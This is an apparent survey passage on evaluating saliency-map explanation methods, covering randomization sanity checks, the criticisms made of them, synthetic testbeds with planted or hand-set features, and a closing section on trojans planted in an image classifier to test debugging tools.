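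The resemblance shows that a picture can be convincing without any information about the network. It doesn't prove that the method failed, because a network may really rely on edges. The structure of convolutional networks also produces edges by itself. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network that slides a single 3 × 3 filter w over the image, applies a ReLU at each position, and adds up the results. Nine filter positions cover each pixel, and the gradient at that pixel is the sum of the weights applied to it at the positions where the ReLU is active. In a uniform region, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient, even if w is random. This applies even to the plain gradient, which passed the randomization tests.

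### What the failure rules out

Every saliency method has invariances, which are changes to the network or the data that don't affect its maps. Adebayo and colleagues infer that researchers can reject a method for a task if it has an invariance incompatible with the task's requirements. For example, debugging a network depends on its weights, so maps that don't depend on the weights can't help.

Failing this test does not show that the method is worthless. The paper allows that such a map might be useful where knowing the architecture is enough, and its conclusion describes the work as a step toward better evaluation, not a verdict on existing methods. In a medical example from Sixt and colleagues, small local details in a brain scan can be enough to predict Alzheimer's disease, and a map that ignores the later layers might still mark them.

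A procedure that used a network's weights as the seed for a picture of random static would pass the randomization tests, because every network would produce a completely different picture, but it would explain nothing. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, accordingly called the tests potentially useful initial checks rather than an ultimate measure of quality. The failures have drawn objections too, and Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of tasks confounds them.

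### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that Guided Backpropagation approximately returns its input image in a certain type of random network. The network has one convolutional layer with many random filters wᵢ, which it applies to small patches yⱼ of the image, and a final layer with random weights Vᵢⱼ:

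S(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢⱼ max(0, wᵢ · yⱼ).

During the backward pass, only filters with wᵢ · yⱼ > 0 contribute to patch j. These filters are random except that they all point partly toward the patch, so their average is a positive multiple of it. The gradient sums them with weights Vᵢⱼ, which are negative as often as positive, so the result is noise. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative weights, so its sum recovers the patch. The result is the same for every class because the classes differ only in their random Vᵢⱼ, and those differences average out.

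The proof also explains why convolutional networks are so susceptible. Their filters are small, and about a thousand are enough to recover 3 × 3 color patches with an error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, each unit takes the whole image as input, so recovery requires far more units. Nie and colleagues confirmed this in experiments, where a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional one with 64 filters.

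For trained networks the argument is less rigorous. Trained filters ignore some patches, such as those without edges, so Guided Backpropagation recovers only part of the image. Nie and colleagues argue that this part is nearly the same for every class, using an approximation based on the similar weight distributions of different units in VGG-16 (a standard image network). Their experiments support this. In one, they altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed.

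### Why later layers stop mattering

Sixt and colleagues found the same failure in several other methods, but with a different cause. These methods treat the class score as "relevance" and distribute it backward through the network. Under a common rule, each unit divides its relevance among the units below it in proportion to their positive contributions. Each layer therefore multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector.

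In a simple example, each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance straight down and 40% across. If all the relevance starts on the left, it is split 60 to 40 after one layer, and if it starts on the right, 40 to 60. After four layers, the splits are 50.08 to 49.92 and 49.92 to 50.08. The network's last layer determines where the relevance starts, but the starting point makes almost no difference by the time the relevance reaches the pixels.

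Sixt and colleagues measured this convergence by starting the backward pass from two random vectors and comparing the results. On a six-layer network, the median cosine similarity under this rule was above 0.999999, where 1 means the same direction. On two large networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, most of the methods they tested also converged and gave almost identical maps for the correct class and a random one. The exceptions included DeepLIFT, which tracks positive and negative contributions and lets them influence each other. When they removed this interaction, the modified version converged, as expected if the interaction is what prevents convergence.

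### What a proof adds to an observed similarity

Any finding that two maps are similar depends on assumptions about the similarity measure, the images and the code. The bug that Sixt and colleagues found shows that these assumptions can fail. A proof that later layers lose their influence doesn't depend on code or on a threshold for "similar". It also covers untested networks that meet its conditions, and it implies further results that experiments can check, as with DeepLIFT.

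*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that earlier theories of these failures describe known behavior but can't predict anything new. That seems too harsh, given the DeepLIFT experiment. The paper also argues that such maps represent the information a network uses, not how much each pixel matters. This would help explain why people have successfully used them to find spurious correlations.

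Proofs have their own auxiliary assumptions. The theorem of Nie and colleagues is about random weights, and the matrix theorem is about infinitely long products, so measurements are needed to show how well each describes a real trained network. Proofs can also contain mistakes, and Nie and colleagues thank Sixt for finding one in theirs. The case against these methods is strong because the proofs and the measurements agree.

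Knowing why a method fails the test can also reveal that a later pass is misleading. Some researchers repaired one of the failing methods by using a different rule for the final, fully connected layers. When Sixt and colleagues randomized the weights of VGG-16, the repaired method's maps changed, but mostly by becoming brighter in some regions and dimmer in others. The fine detail within each region stayed the same, because the convolutional layers still used the old rule and the relevance still converged in those layers.

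## The dispute over what failing the randomization test shows

Critics of the randomization test generally accept its premise that a map can't explain a network if it doesn't depend on the network. They object to how Adebayo and colleagues ran the test, particularly their use of absolute values and their choice of tasks, similarity measures and randomization order. Each choice adds an auxiliary assumption, and researchers have checked most of these assumptions by changing the choice and rerunning the test.

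### Dropped signs and black pixels

The dispute began when a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that networks with random weights give explanations much like those of trained networks. For Integrated Gradients on MNIST digits, the rank correlation between the maps from the random and trained networks was nearly 1. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had both helped to invent Integrated Gradients, replied in a note about the paper that one can learn little about the networks from this correlation.

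With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel zero, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. Once the signs are gone, all those pixels tie for last place in both maps. If a fraction p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other absolute values are unrelated, the rank correlation is about

3p / (3p + (1 − p)²),

which is 0.86 for p = 0.5 and 0.98 for p = 0.8. Any two networks would therefore get a near-perfect score on these images.

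When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as they randomized the output layer. Multiplication by the input explains the remaining correlation, since multiplying the images by random vectors also gave maps with an average correlation of 0.42. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

Sundararajan and Taly tested only Integrated Gradients, and only on MNIST, and they say they have not shown saliency methods to be trustworthy. In the full paper, Adebayo and colleagues added correlations that keep the signs of the values. They also defended testing the picture, arguing that properties such as completeness usually can't be visualized and won't affect how people perceive a map. Sundararajan and Taly agree that people look at the picture rather than the numbers, and suggest showing positive and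 negative values in separate color channels.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, removed the multiplication by the input. For photographs classified by an Inception network, this nearly halved the structural similarity (SSIM) between the original and randomized maps. For a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, randomization changed the maps with or without the multiplication, and the median cosine similarity was close to zero. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and a word's importance is the sum of the importance values for those numbers. Positive and negative values cancel in the sum, so the maps reflect little of the input.

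Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that results for images don't carry over directly to text. They may be right, but they used SSIM for the images and cosine similarity for the text, so part of the contrast could come from the measures. When they used rank correlation for both, the correlation fell to about zero in each case. Their advice to compute a map with and without the multiplication and compare the two doesn't depend on whether image results carry over to text.

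### Tasks on which the right map may not change

The randomization test assumes that the correct map for the trained network differs from the correct map for the random one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that this assumption can be false. An MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background. A random network still responds to the digit, so a sound method could highlight the digit for both networks. Many ImageNet photographs also show a single centered object.

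They describe the problem with a causal graph of four variables: the task T, the image X, the network M (trained or random) and the saliency map S. Arrows run from X and M to S, because the map depends on the image and the network. Arrows also run from T to X and M, because the task supplies the images and determines what the trained network learns. Yona and Greenfeld therefore treat the task as a confounder and average over tasks to remove its influence. For an image x, the effect of replacing a random network with a trained one is then

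Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(T = t | X = x),

where Mₜ is a network trained on task t and M′ is a random network. The original test looks at one term of this sum.

To get another term in Λ(x), Yona and Greenfeld invented a task in which half of the MNIST digits are missing their bottom half, and trained a network to tell damaged digits from intact ones. On an intact digit, this network's Guided Backpropagation map looked very different from a random network's. If the two tasks are equally likely beforehand, an intact digit comes from the ordinary task with probability 2/3 and from the new one with probability 1/3, because only half of the new task's digits are intact. So Λ(x) is not zero even if the difference is zero on the ordinary task.

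Yona and Greenfeld also built tasks in which they knew what the map should highlight. In one task, each image paired two small photographs in random positions, one from a group of five classes such as "espresso" and the other from a second group of five such as "baboon". The correct label was always the class from the first group. They fine-tuned an image network, ResNet18, on these pairs until its accuracy was about 0.77. In their examples, Guided Backpropagation maps of the fine-tuned network highlighted only the espresso, while maps of a random network and of ResNet18 before fine-tuning highlighted both photographs. The plain gradient did equally well. In another task, each image contained a digit and a simple shape, and one network had learned to name the digit and another the shape. Both methods highlighted the right object for each network.

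These results contradict the claim that Guided Backpropagation maps never depend on the network, although the evidence consists of example maps judged by eye. The earlier failures still stand. "Confounding" is a slightly misleading name for the problem, because Adebayo and colleagues held the image fixed and changed the network themselves. The difference they measured on each task was therefore the effect of changing the network, but it is unclear whether that effect is the same on other tasks. Averaging over tasks doesn't settle this, because the average depends on which tasks are included and how they are weighted. Giving the damaged digits a tiny weight, for example, would bring Λ(x) back near zero.

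A failure on an ordinary task is a testbed artifact if the right map was the same for both networks. The paired photographs can't show whether this explains the failures of Guided Backpropagation, because Yona and Greenfeld compared only whole networks. Fine-tuning may have changed the early layers of ResNet18 so that they respond less to baboons, in which case a method that ignores the later layers would still highlight the espresso. Randomizing only the last layer of the fine-tuned network would help settle the question, but Yona and Greenfeld don't report that experiment.

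Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should explain or debug a model with a method that is independent of that model. But they object that this requirement may be too weak to be useful. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation both meet it on the new tasks, so it gives no reason to prefer the gradient.

### Noise as a way to pass

If the digit is the right answer for both networks, a sound method should give similar maps for both, but the gradient maps changed substantially. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) attributes the change to a weakness of the gradient method, the noise in its maps.

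SSIM compares two maps patch by patch. For a patch A of one map and the matching patch B of the other, it is

[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)],

where μ is the mean of a patch, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the second factor becomes

C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂).

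If both variances are 0.04 and C₂ is 0.0009, the second factor is 1 for identical patches and about 0.01 for unrelated ones. Binder and colleagues proved that, when the means are fixed and the covariance isn't negative, the expected SSIM is lowest at zero covariance. They proved similar results for rank correlation and for a normalized squared distance. Since low similarity counts as a good result, random static does about as well as any method can.

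Gradients in ReLU networks behave much like noise. Gradient times input inherits this noise, and Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad inherit some of it. These methods would get low similarity scores even if they responded only weakly to what the network had learned. Noise therefore makes it easier for unsound methods to pass, so passing is weaker evidence. But noise can't explain failures, such as the high similarity of Guided Backpropagation maps, because adding independent noise to two similar maps makes them less alike.

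Other measures can make unrelated maps look alike. Cosine similarity, for example, is high for any two smooth maps with only positive values. If each map's values have a standard deviation of a fifth of their mean, two unrelated maps have a cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + 0.2²), or 0.96. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which introduces an image classifier that produces its own saliency maps, reports a cosine similarity of 0.963 between the original maps and those produced after full randomization. That score alone would suggest a clear failure, but the rank correlation between image patches was negative, and the top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, where chance gives 0.10.

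### Layers that the randomization leaves intact

Binder and colleagues also argue that a good method should partly fail the test. Cascading randomization starts at the output, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. The network can then be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact lower layers and g is the randomized upper ones. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, neither can g(φ(x)), whatever the weights of g are. A faithful map has to give that pixel a value near zero both before and after randomization, which makes the two maps similar.

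They demonstrated this on VGG-16 by randomizing everything above layer 12 and computing the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that several of them had helped to invent. For five different sets of random weights, the maps still showed the outline of a fish and the flagstick on a golf course, and still gave little relevance to the surface of a lake and the grass. Maps of the activations at layer 12 already had much the same pattern.

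Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. Take two equally large groups of inputs to a unit, with every activation in one group at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the weights are random with mean zero and the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's total exceeds it with a probability of at most

1/2 − arctan(10)/π ≈ 0.03.

The theorem covers a single unit, but the VGG-16 maps are consistent with the same thing happening across many layers.

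Skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes were still correlated with the original scores. The LRP map hardly changed, because most of it came through the skip connection. The part that came through the randomized weights did change, but it was small, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

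It is hard to say how much similarity this argument excuses, because nobody knows the correct map for a half-randomized network. The argument applies to features that the lower layers ignore and regions where they activate strongly. It doesn't imply that the map should be the same for every class, since the randomized layers still combine the features differently for each class. So it doesn't explain the finding by Sixt and colleagues that, with the trained weights in place, several methods give almost identical maps for the correct class and a random one.

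Binder and colleagues also ran an occlusion test, which changes the image rather than the network. They replaced the 30 regions that a map ranked highest with blurred copies and measured how far the network's confidence fell. On three networks, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The randomization test had ranked Guided Backpropagation below all three.

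This is good evidence that Guided Backpropagation finds regions that matter to these networks, but weaker evidence that it finds them using information from the network itself, because a map of the conspicuous outlines might also do well on photographs of single objects. The experiment didn't include an edge detector, which would have been a useful comparison. Binder and colleagues admit that partly blurred images are implausible inputs and that the results depend on how one blurs them. They still prefer the occlusion test because it is at least run on the trained network that people want to understand. They recommend using the randomization test only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank methods that pass.

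### Two repairs

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the test in two ways, both first presented in their 2023 workshop paper *Sanity Checks Revisited*. One version averages out the noise by computing maps for 50 slightly perturbed copies of each image, then compares the average maps before and after randomization. As the noise objection predicts, similarity rose strongly for gradient-based methods and hardly changed for Guided Backpropagation.

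But the gap between methods stayed large. The biggest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Hedström and colleagues read this drop as support for Binder and colleagues, and its direction does support them. But its small size suggests that noise accounts for only a small part of the difference between methods, unless the averaging left most of the noise in place.

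The other version drops the comparison of maps altogether. It sorts the values of a map into 100 bins and computes the entropy

ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. Entropy is low if most pixels fall into a few bins and high if they spread evenly. The score is the relative increase in entropy after the whole network is random:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained.

The idea is that a map of a network that has learned nothing should be more disordered than a map of a trained one. Random static has no advantage here because it is equally disordered before and after the network is randomized. In the experiments, Guided Backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad, and no method was best on every network and dataset. In some settings, LRP, GradCAM or SmoothGrad scored slightly below random static.

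Entropy also has a limitation, because it doesn't depend on where the pixels are. If randomization moved every bright pixel from the cat to the sofa, the entropy would stay the same and the method would score zero, even though its map had changed completely. This version of the test measures whether maps become more disordered rather than whether they depend on the weights.

To see whether the repairs made the test more reliable, Hedström and colleagues checked whether small disturbances to the images or weights left the results unchanged and large ones changed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 across 16 combinations of networks, datasets and sets of methods. Each repaired version scored higher than the original in 12 of the 16, often only slightly, and the highest score was 0.74.

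Hedström and colleagues also tried randomizing from the input upward, as Binder and colleagues had suggested. In either direction, accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance after the first layer was randomized. But every method's maps changed more when the randomization started at the input, including those of Guided Backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected. They conclude that all the methods they tested respond to the weights to some degree, but this is a weak requirement. A method that used only the first layer of a network would also pass the reversed test, so the test can't detect the fault that Sixt and colleagues found.

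### How recent papers use the test

The test is still widely used, and some papers take more of this criticism into account than others. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) applied the top-down version to a new image classifier whose predictions are sums of contributions from separate patches. The correlations fell below 0.5, which they took as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model actually uses. A low correlation can't show that, because random static would also produce one, so the classifier's architecture is better evidence for their claim than the test result.

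*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomized layers from the top down, from the bottom up, and one at a time. In both the top-down and bottom-up runs, the structure in its example maps disappeared after the first step. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) used the entropy version of the test on satellite and aerial images and concluded that randomization measures are robust for such images.

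*Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, and reports two other measures for fully randomized networks. One of them, the rank correlation of absolute values, is still open to earlier objections, because the proof about noise also covers rank correlation and Sundararajan and Taly objected to using absolute values. Randomizing the whole network does address the objection about intact layers.

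*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) runs the test on its own method, SplitLRP, while acknowledging the criticism. Randomizing the last three layers of VGG-16 hardly changed the maps by two measures (rank correlation with the original maps was about 1.00 and similarity of edge directions about 0.99), but changed them a good deal by a third (SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting such methods, calls the tests necessary but not sufficient and repeats the 2018 verdict on Guided Backpropagation.

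### Which verdicts of 2018 survive

A narrower version of the verdict on Guided Backpropagation still holds. The method's maps depend on the network, at least on the early layers, and on some tasks they highlight the right object, but they contain very little information about what the later layers do. The evidence for this comes from Nie and colleagues and from Sixt and colleagues, so it doesn't depend on SSIM, dropped signs or a comparison with a half-randomized network. The verdict on Guided GradCAM is less certain, because one of the two maps it multiplies together uses the last layer.

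The 2018 paper's distinction between signed and unsigned maps has held up for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. The unsigned maps are unreliable because the input remains visible in them, and removing the multiplication by the input largely fixes this.

The dispute has most weakened the results for methods that passed the test. Gradient maps do change under randomization, but noise would make them change anyway, so passing is little evidence that they are faithful. The gradient's ranking above Guided Backpropagation doesn't hold in general, since it reverses under occlusion and under the entropy version of the test. Guided Backpropagation may even be better for finding which part of a photograph matters to a network, rather than why the network chose one class over another.

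## Image classifiers with planted features or hand-set weights

A randomization test can show that a saliency map changes when the network does, but not that the map highlights the features the network uses. To check that, researchers need to know which features those are. They can arrange this by altering a set of images so that only one known feature, such as a watermark, predicts the label, and then training a network on them. If the network classifies nearly all new images correctly, it must be using the watermark, and its saliency maps should highlight it.

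### One feature that predicts the label

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) starts with the example of a network that learns to detect cancer from X-rays taken at a general hospital and a cancer center. The cancer center prints a small timestamp on its images. The network may learn to rely on the timestamp, and its developers would want a saliency map to reveal this.

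To test whether an attribution map highlights a watermark that the network uses, Zhou and colleagues first make the original image content less useful for predicting the label. Otherwise, the network could ignore the watermark and use that content. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add the watermark to the images whose new label is positive. A network that ignores the watermark is right at most max(r, 1 − r) of the time on average. With r = 0.5, its probability of getting at least 95% of the labels right on a test set of 200 images is about 10⁻⁴⁴.

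The experiments used photographs of eight bird species, in pairs that are easy to confuse, and five kinds of artifact: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, and changes in brightness or hue. Of 100 networks trained on labels assigned by coin flip, 70% classified more than 95% of the test images correctly. For these networks, the team computed the share of each map's total absolute value inside the altered region, which should be close to 100%. They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP. The last two compare the network's scores on many altered copies of an image. LIME hides random sets of patches and fits a simple linear model to the scores, and SHAP estimates the average effect of adding a feature to random sets of the others.

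No method consistently scored close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. A map of random static would score 40%. SHAP was better at finding conspicuous watermarks than faint ones, although people mostly need help with the faint ones.

Maps often highlighted the watermark in images that had one, but not the empty corner in images that didn't. If only positive images have a watermark, an empty corner is evidence for the negative class, so a network can legitimately use it. Zhou and colleagues therefore count the corner as the right answer for both classes.

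Their guarantee concerns accuracy and allows the network's score to depend slightly on the rest of the image. This dependence can look large when the test adds up absolute attribution values. Suppose the gradient in a 224 by 224 pixel image has size 1 at each of 2,000 watermark pixels and 0.05 at each of the other 48,176. The watermark gets only 45% of the total (2,000 out of 4,409), even though the background effects would mostly cancel out if their signs were random. The gradient's low percentages could therefore be partly an artifact of the testbed. This explanation is less convincing for GradCAM and LIME, which assign values to whole regions rather than single pixels.

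The method also works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network reached 97% accuracy, so it had to be using the articles. Many researchers read attention weights as a measure of each word's importance. The articles received 8.6% of the network's total attention weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

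### Rules that combine several objects

A network can rely on several regions of an image at once. For example, it might recognize a baseball bat from the combination of a hitter and a glove (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022, *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*). The paper uses small black images with up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. Any object can be absent, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The researchers labeled these combinations by seven different rules and trained a network for each rule. Two rules depend on one object, such as "1 if the large box is present", and the other five combine objects, such as "1 if both boxes are present".

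Kim and colleagues then checked each network on new images of every combination. Some combinations differ by only one object, so this check shows which objects change the network's answer. It tests the network directly, whereas Zhou and colleagues used accuracy to infer what their networks relied on.

A method succeeded on a combination if more than half of the map's total value fell on the objects that mattered. On the one-object rules, most of the ten methods passed this threshold on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation did not. The gradient had passed the original randomization tests, so its failure here fits the suspicion that noise helped it pass them. On the rules with several objects, only one version of layer-wise relevance propagation succeeded on every combination, and it did so on just one rule. Integrated Gradients highlighted essentially every object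 under every rule, so a user could not have worked out the rule from its maps. Putting photographs of baseball stadiums behind the objects lowered the worst scores further.

The right answer is harder to define for these rules, however. Under one of them, an image with the large box is a 1 if the small box is also present and a 0 if it isn't. Without the large box, the label depends on the letter, with A meaning 0 and B meaning 1. An image with an A and the large box but no small box is therefore a 0, and according to the answer key, the map should highlight the large box. But erasing the large box would leave an A alone, which is also a 0, and erasing the letter wouldn't change the label either. Only adding the small box would. A method that measures importance by erasing objects would correctly give the large box no importance, and the test would count this as a failure.

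All the methods failed on images that had the large box but not the small one. But they also failed on images with both boxes, where erasing the small box does change the label, so the answer key can explain only some of the failures.

### What predicts the label and what the network uses

Training data determine which features are useful, but not which ones a network uses. Suppose every image has a shape in the center with value c and a mark at the edge with value e, and both values equal the label y, which is 1 or −1. The testbed's ground truth includes only the shape. The networks f = c, f = e and f = (c + e)/2 all have perfect accuracy. If training produces f = e, a sound method gives the mark all the importance and scores 0%, while a method that ignores the network and highlights the center of every image scores 100%.

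Training can easily produce a network close to f = e. Suppose the mark is bolder than the shape, so that e = 3y, and the network is f = w₁c + w₂e with both weights starting at zero. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so w₂ is always three times w₁. The shape then contributes w₁y to the output and the mark contributes 9w₁y, or 90% of the total. Researchers can't detect this reliance on the mark from the network's accuracy on ordinary images, but they can by showing it an image in which the two features disagree.

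In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, one with a rectangle in the center and a smaller rectangle at the edge, the other with a round object in each place. The network classified both correctly. When they split the images to test the center and edge objects separately, it still classified both edge objects correctly, but its accuracy on the center objects was 50%, which is chance. It had learned to ignore the center. The experiment shows that this can happen, but with only two training images it doesn't show how often.

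Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem in an earlier testbed, which combined dogs and birds with backgrounds that predicted the class perfectly. Its makers expected saliency maps to highlight the background. But when Zhou and colleagues trained a network on these images, it was accurate when given either the background or the animal alone, so no one could know in advance that the maps should highlight the background.

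Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, examined the problem in graph neural networks, which classify networks of connected nodes, such as molecules. Testbeds for these usually plant a small pattern in a random graph and require the method to find it. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, summarizes the pitfalls that they identified. A sound method can miss the pattern if:

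- the network treats that class as its default and looks only for evidence of the other class
- part of the pattern is enough to identify the class
- the network performs poorly on the task
- the architecture forces the network to mix in information from outside the pattern.

The remaining pitfall arises when the pattern always consists of the nearest nodes, because a procedure that marks those nodes will find it without using the network. This raises the probability that an unsound method passes (u in the earlier calculation), while the other pitfalls lower the probability that a sound one does (s). Faber and colleagues built three new testbeds to avoid these problems, and according to Chaszczewicz no method did well on all three.

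*DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022) confirmed some of these pitfalls with a graph network built from small decision trees, which people can read directly. In one popular testbed, each graph contains either a "house" of five nodes or a cycle. The network learned to count house nodes and to output "house" if there were at least five and "cycle" otherwise. It did not check for a cycle, so a method that doesn't highlight the cycle is right about this network. A conventional network might learn a different rule, but its accuracy would not show which rule it had learned.

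Müller and colleagues also looked at MUTAG, a dataset of real molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations. Several papers had treated a group of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms as the correct explanation, but every molecule in MUTAG contains this group, so it can't distinguish the classes. A simple rule based on counting connections is 89% accurate. Part of the confusion came from papers that used a different dataset under the same name.

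*B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) is a newer testbed of real molecules, with several tasks for which the reason behind each label is known. It also found limitations in existing methods for graph networks, so the poor results of earlier tests are not confined to artificial graphs. But the network may base its answer on something other than the known reason for the label, and a sound method can still look wrong if the network has learned such a shortcut.

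### Features that help without predicting anything

Conversely, a network may use a feature that is listed as irrelevant in the answer key. Suppose x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n, where y is the label (1 or −1) and n is random noise with a standard deviation of 2. The sign of x₁ matches the label about 69% of the time. By itself, x₂ contains no information about the label, but subtracting it from x₁ removes the noise and leaves exactly y. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. A patch of background in a photograph can be one if it helps a network correct for the lighting.

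Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, so a method that highlights x₂ is wrong by their definition. They trained three types of network to distinguish T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds. In some images they smoothed the noise, so that the background near a block resembled the noise on top of it and could act as a suppressor. They tested 16 methods on four tasks and compared the methods with two edge detectors, random static and the image itself.

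With the smoothed noise, most methods scored lower, and a simple edge detector beat nearly all of them on two of the tasks. In one of these tasks, blocks appeared in random positions and orientations. Clark and colleagues caution that the blocks were very conspicuous, which made them easy for an edge detector to find.

The methods may have scored lower because they highlighted background that the networks ignored, or because the networks used the background to remove noise and the methods correctly highlighted it. The answer key counts the highlighting as an error in both cases. Clark and colleagues defend this by arguing that people expect an explanation to show features related to the outcome. A doctor, for example, may conclude that a highlighted part of a scan is related to the disease. Their results are therefore good evidence against using these methods to learn which features are associated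 with a disease, but weaker evidence against the claim that the methods show what a network uses.

### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues avoid the mismatch by choosing the network's weights themselves. In their main testbed, images contain patches of different colors on a fixed background, and the network has to name the color that covers the most pixels. They build it from ReLUs. The function

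Gᵢ(x) = max(0, max(0, x − i) − max(0, x − i − 1))

is 1 if the whole number x is greater than i, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting G₅(x) from G₄(x) therefore gives 1 if x is exactly 5 and 0 for any other whole number. Three detectors of this kind check a pixel's red, green and blue values, and max(0, R + G + B − 2) is 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, and each pixel in a colored patch matters equally to the count.

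Zhang and colleagues test the claim that a method is faithful for every network in a class. Their score combines how much of the method's map falls on relevant pixels with how much of the relevant area the map covers. A method passes at 0.5.

Many of the results depended on settings. Integrated Gradients failed with the usual black baseline but passed when the baseline was the true background, a very dark gray. Whether LIME passed depended on the algorithm used to divide the image into patches. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often mislabeled them as evidence for or against the answer. GradCAM passed when the test counted only positive evidence and allowed for its blurry maps.

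The failure of Integrated Gradients refutes the claim that it works with a black baseline. It could still work with a suitable baseline, but that is hard to use in practice because nobody knows which baseline suits an ordinary photograph.

The same network can be used to check other tests of interpretability methods, such as versions of the occlusion test that add or remove pixels in the order that a map ranks them. Zhang and colleagues ranked the methods this way and compared the result with the ranking from the known answer. The rank correlation was 0.42 for adding pixels and 0.61 for removing them. They then changed the network so that it responded erratically to unfamiliar colors, as trained networks often do with unfamiliar inputs, and the correlations fell to 0.02 and 0.47. This is a reason to be cautious about the occlusion results that favored Guided Backpropagation, although the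 blurred regions in that experiment were probably less unfamiliar to the network than a new color.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network, like most hand-built testbeds, doesn't fully resemble a trained one. They also tested no transformers. The color detectors are unusually abrupt. On the straight line from the gray background (20, 20, 20) to the orange (255, 127, 0), the orange detector stays at zero for more than 99.7% of the way and then rises to 1. A version of Integrated Gradients that samples too few points on the line could miss the rise and fail for a reason that might never matter on a trained network.

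### Planted trojans

Saliency maps can explain a mistake only if someone already has an image that causes it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether interpretability methods could help people find mistakes that don't appear in their data. They planted 12 trojans in ResNet-50, each a hidden association between a trigger, such as a smiley face, and a wrong answer. To plant them, the team continued training the network on ordinary photographs mixed with a few altered or relabeled ones, about one in 3,000 for most triggers. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

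| Type of trojan | Example | How often the trigger worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch inserted into the image | Any image with a smiley face becomes "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Change of visual style | A piggy bank in the style of jellybeans becomes "ruler" | 82–100% |
| Object that occurs naturally in the photograph | Any image with a fork becomes "cicada" | 31–43% |

The last column directly measures each trigger's effect on the network, so the answer key doesn't depend on guessing what the network learned. It also shows that the natural triggers are weaker. The fork works only 31% of the time, so missing it counts less against a method than missing the smiley face.

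Casper and colleagues first tested 16 saliency methods on an easier task than finding an unknown trigger. They supplied images that already contained a patch and measured how well each map matched the patch's location. Most of the methods struggled to beat an edge detector. They seem unlikely to do better at debugging in practice, where the user would also have to find images containing the trigger.

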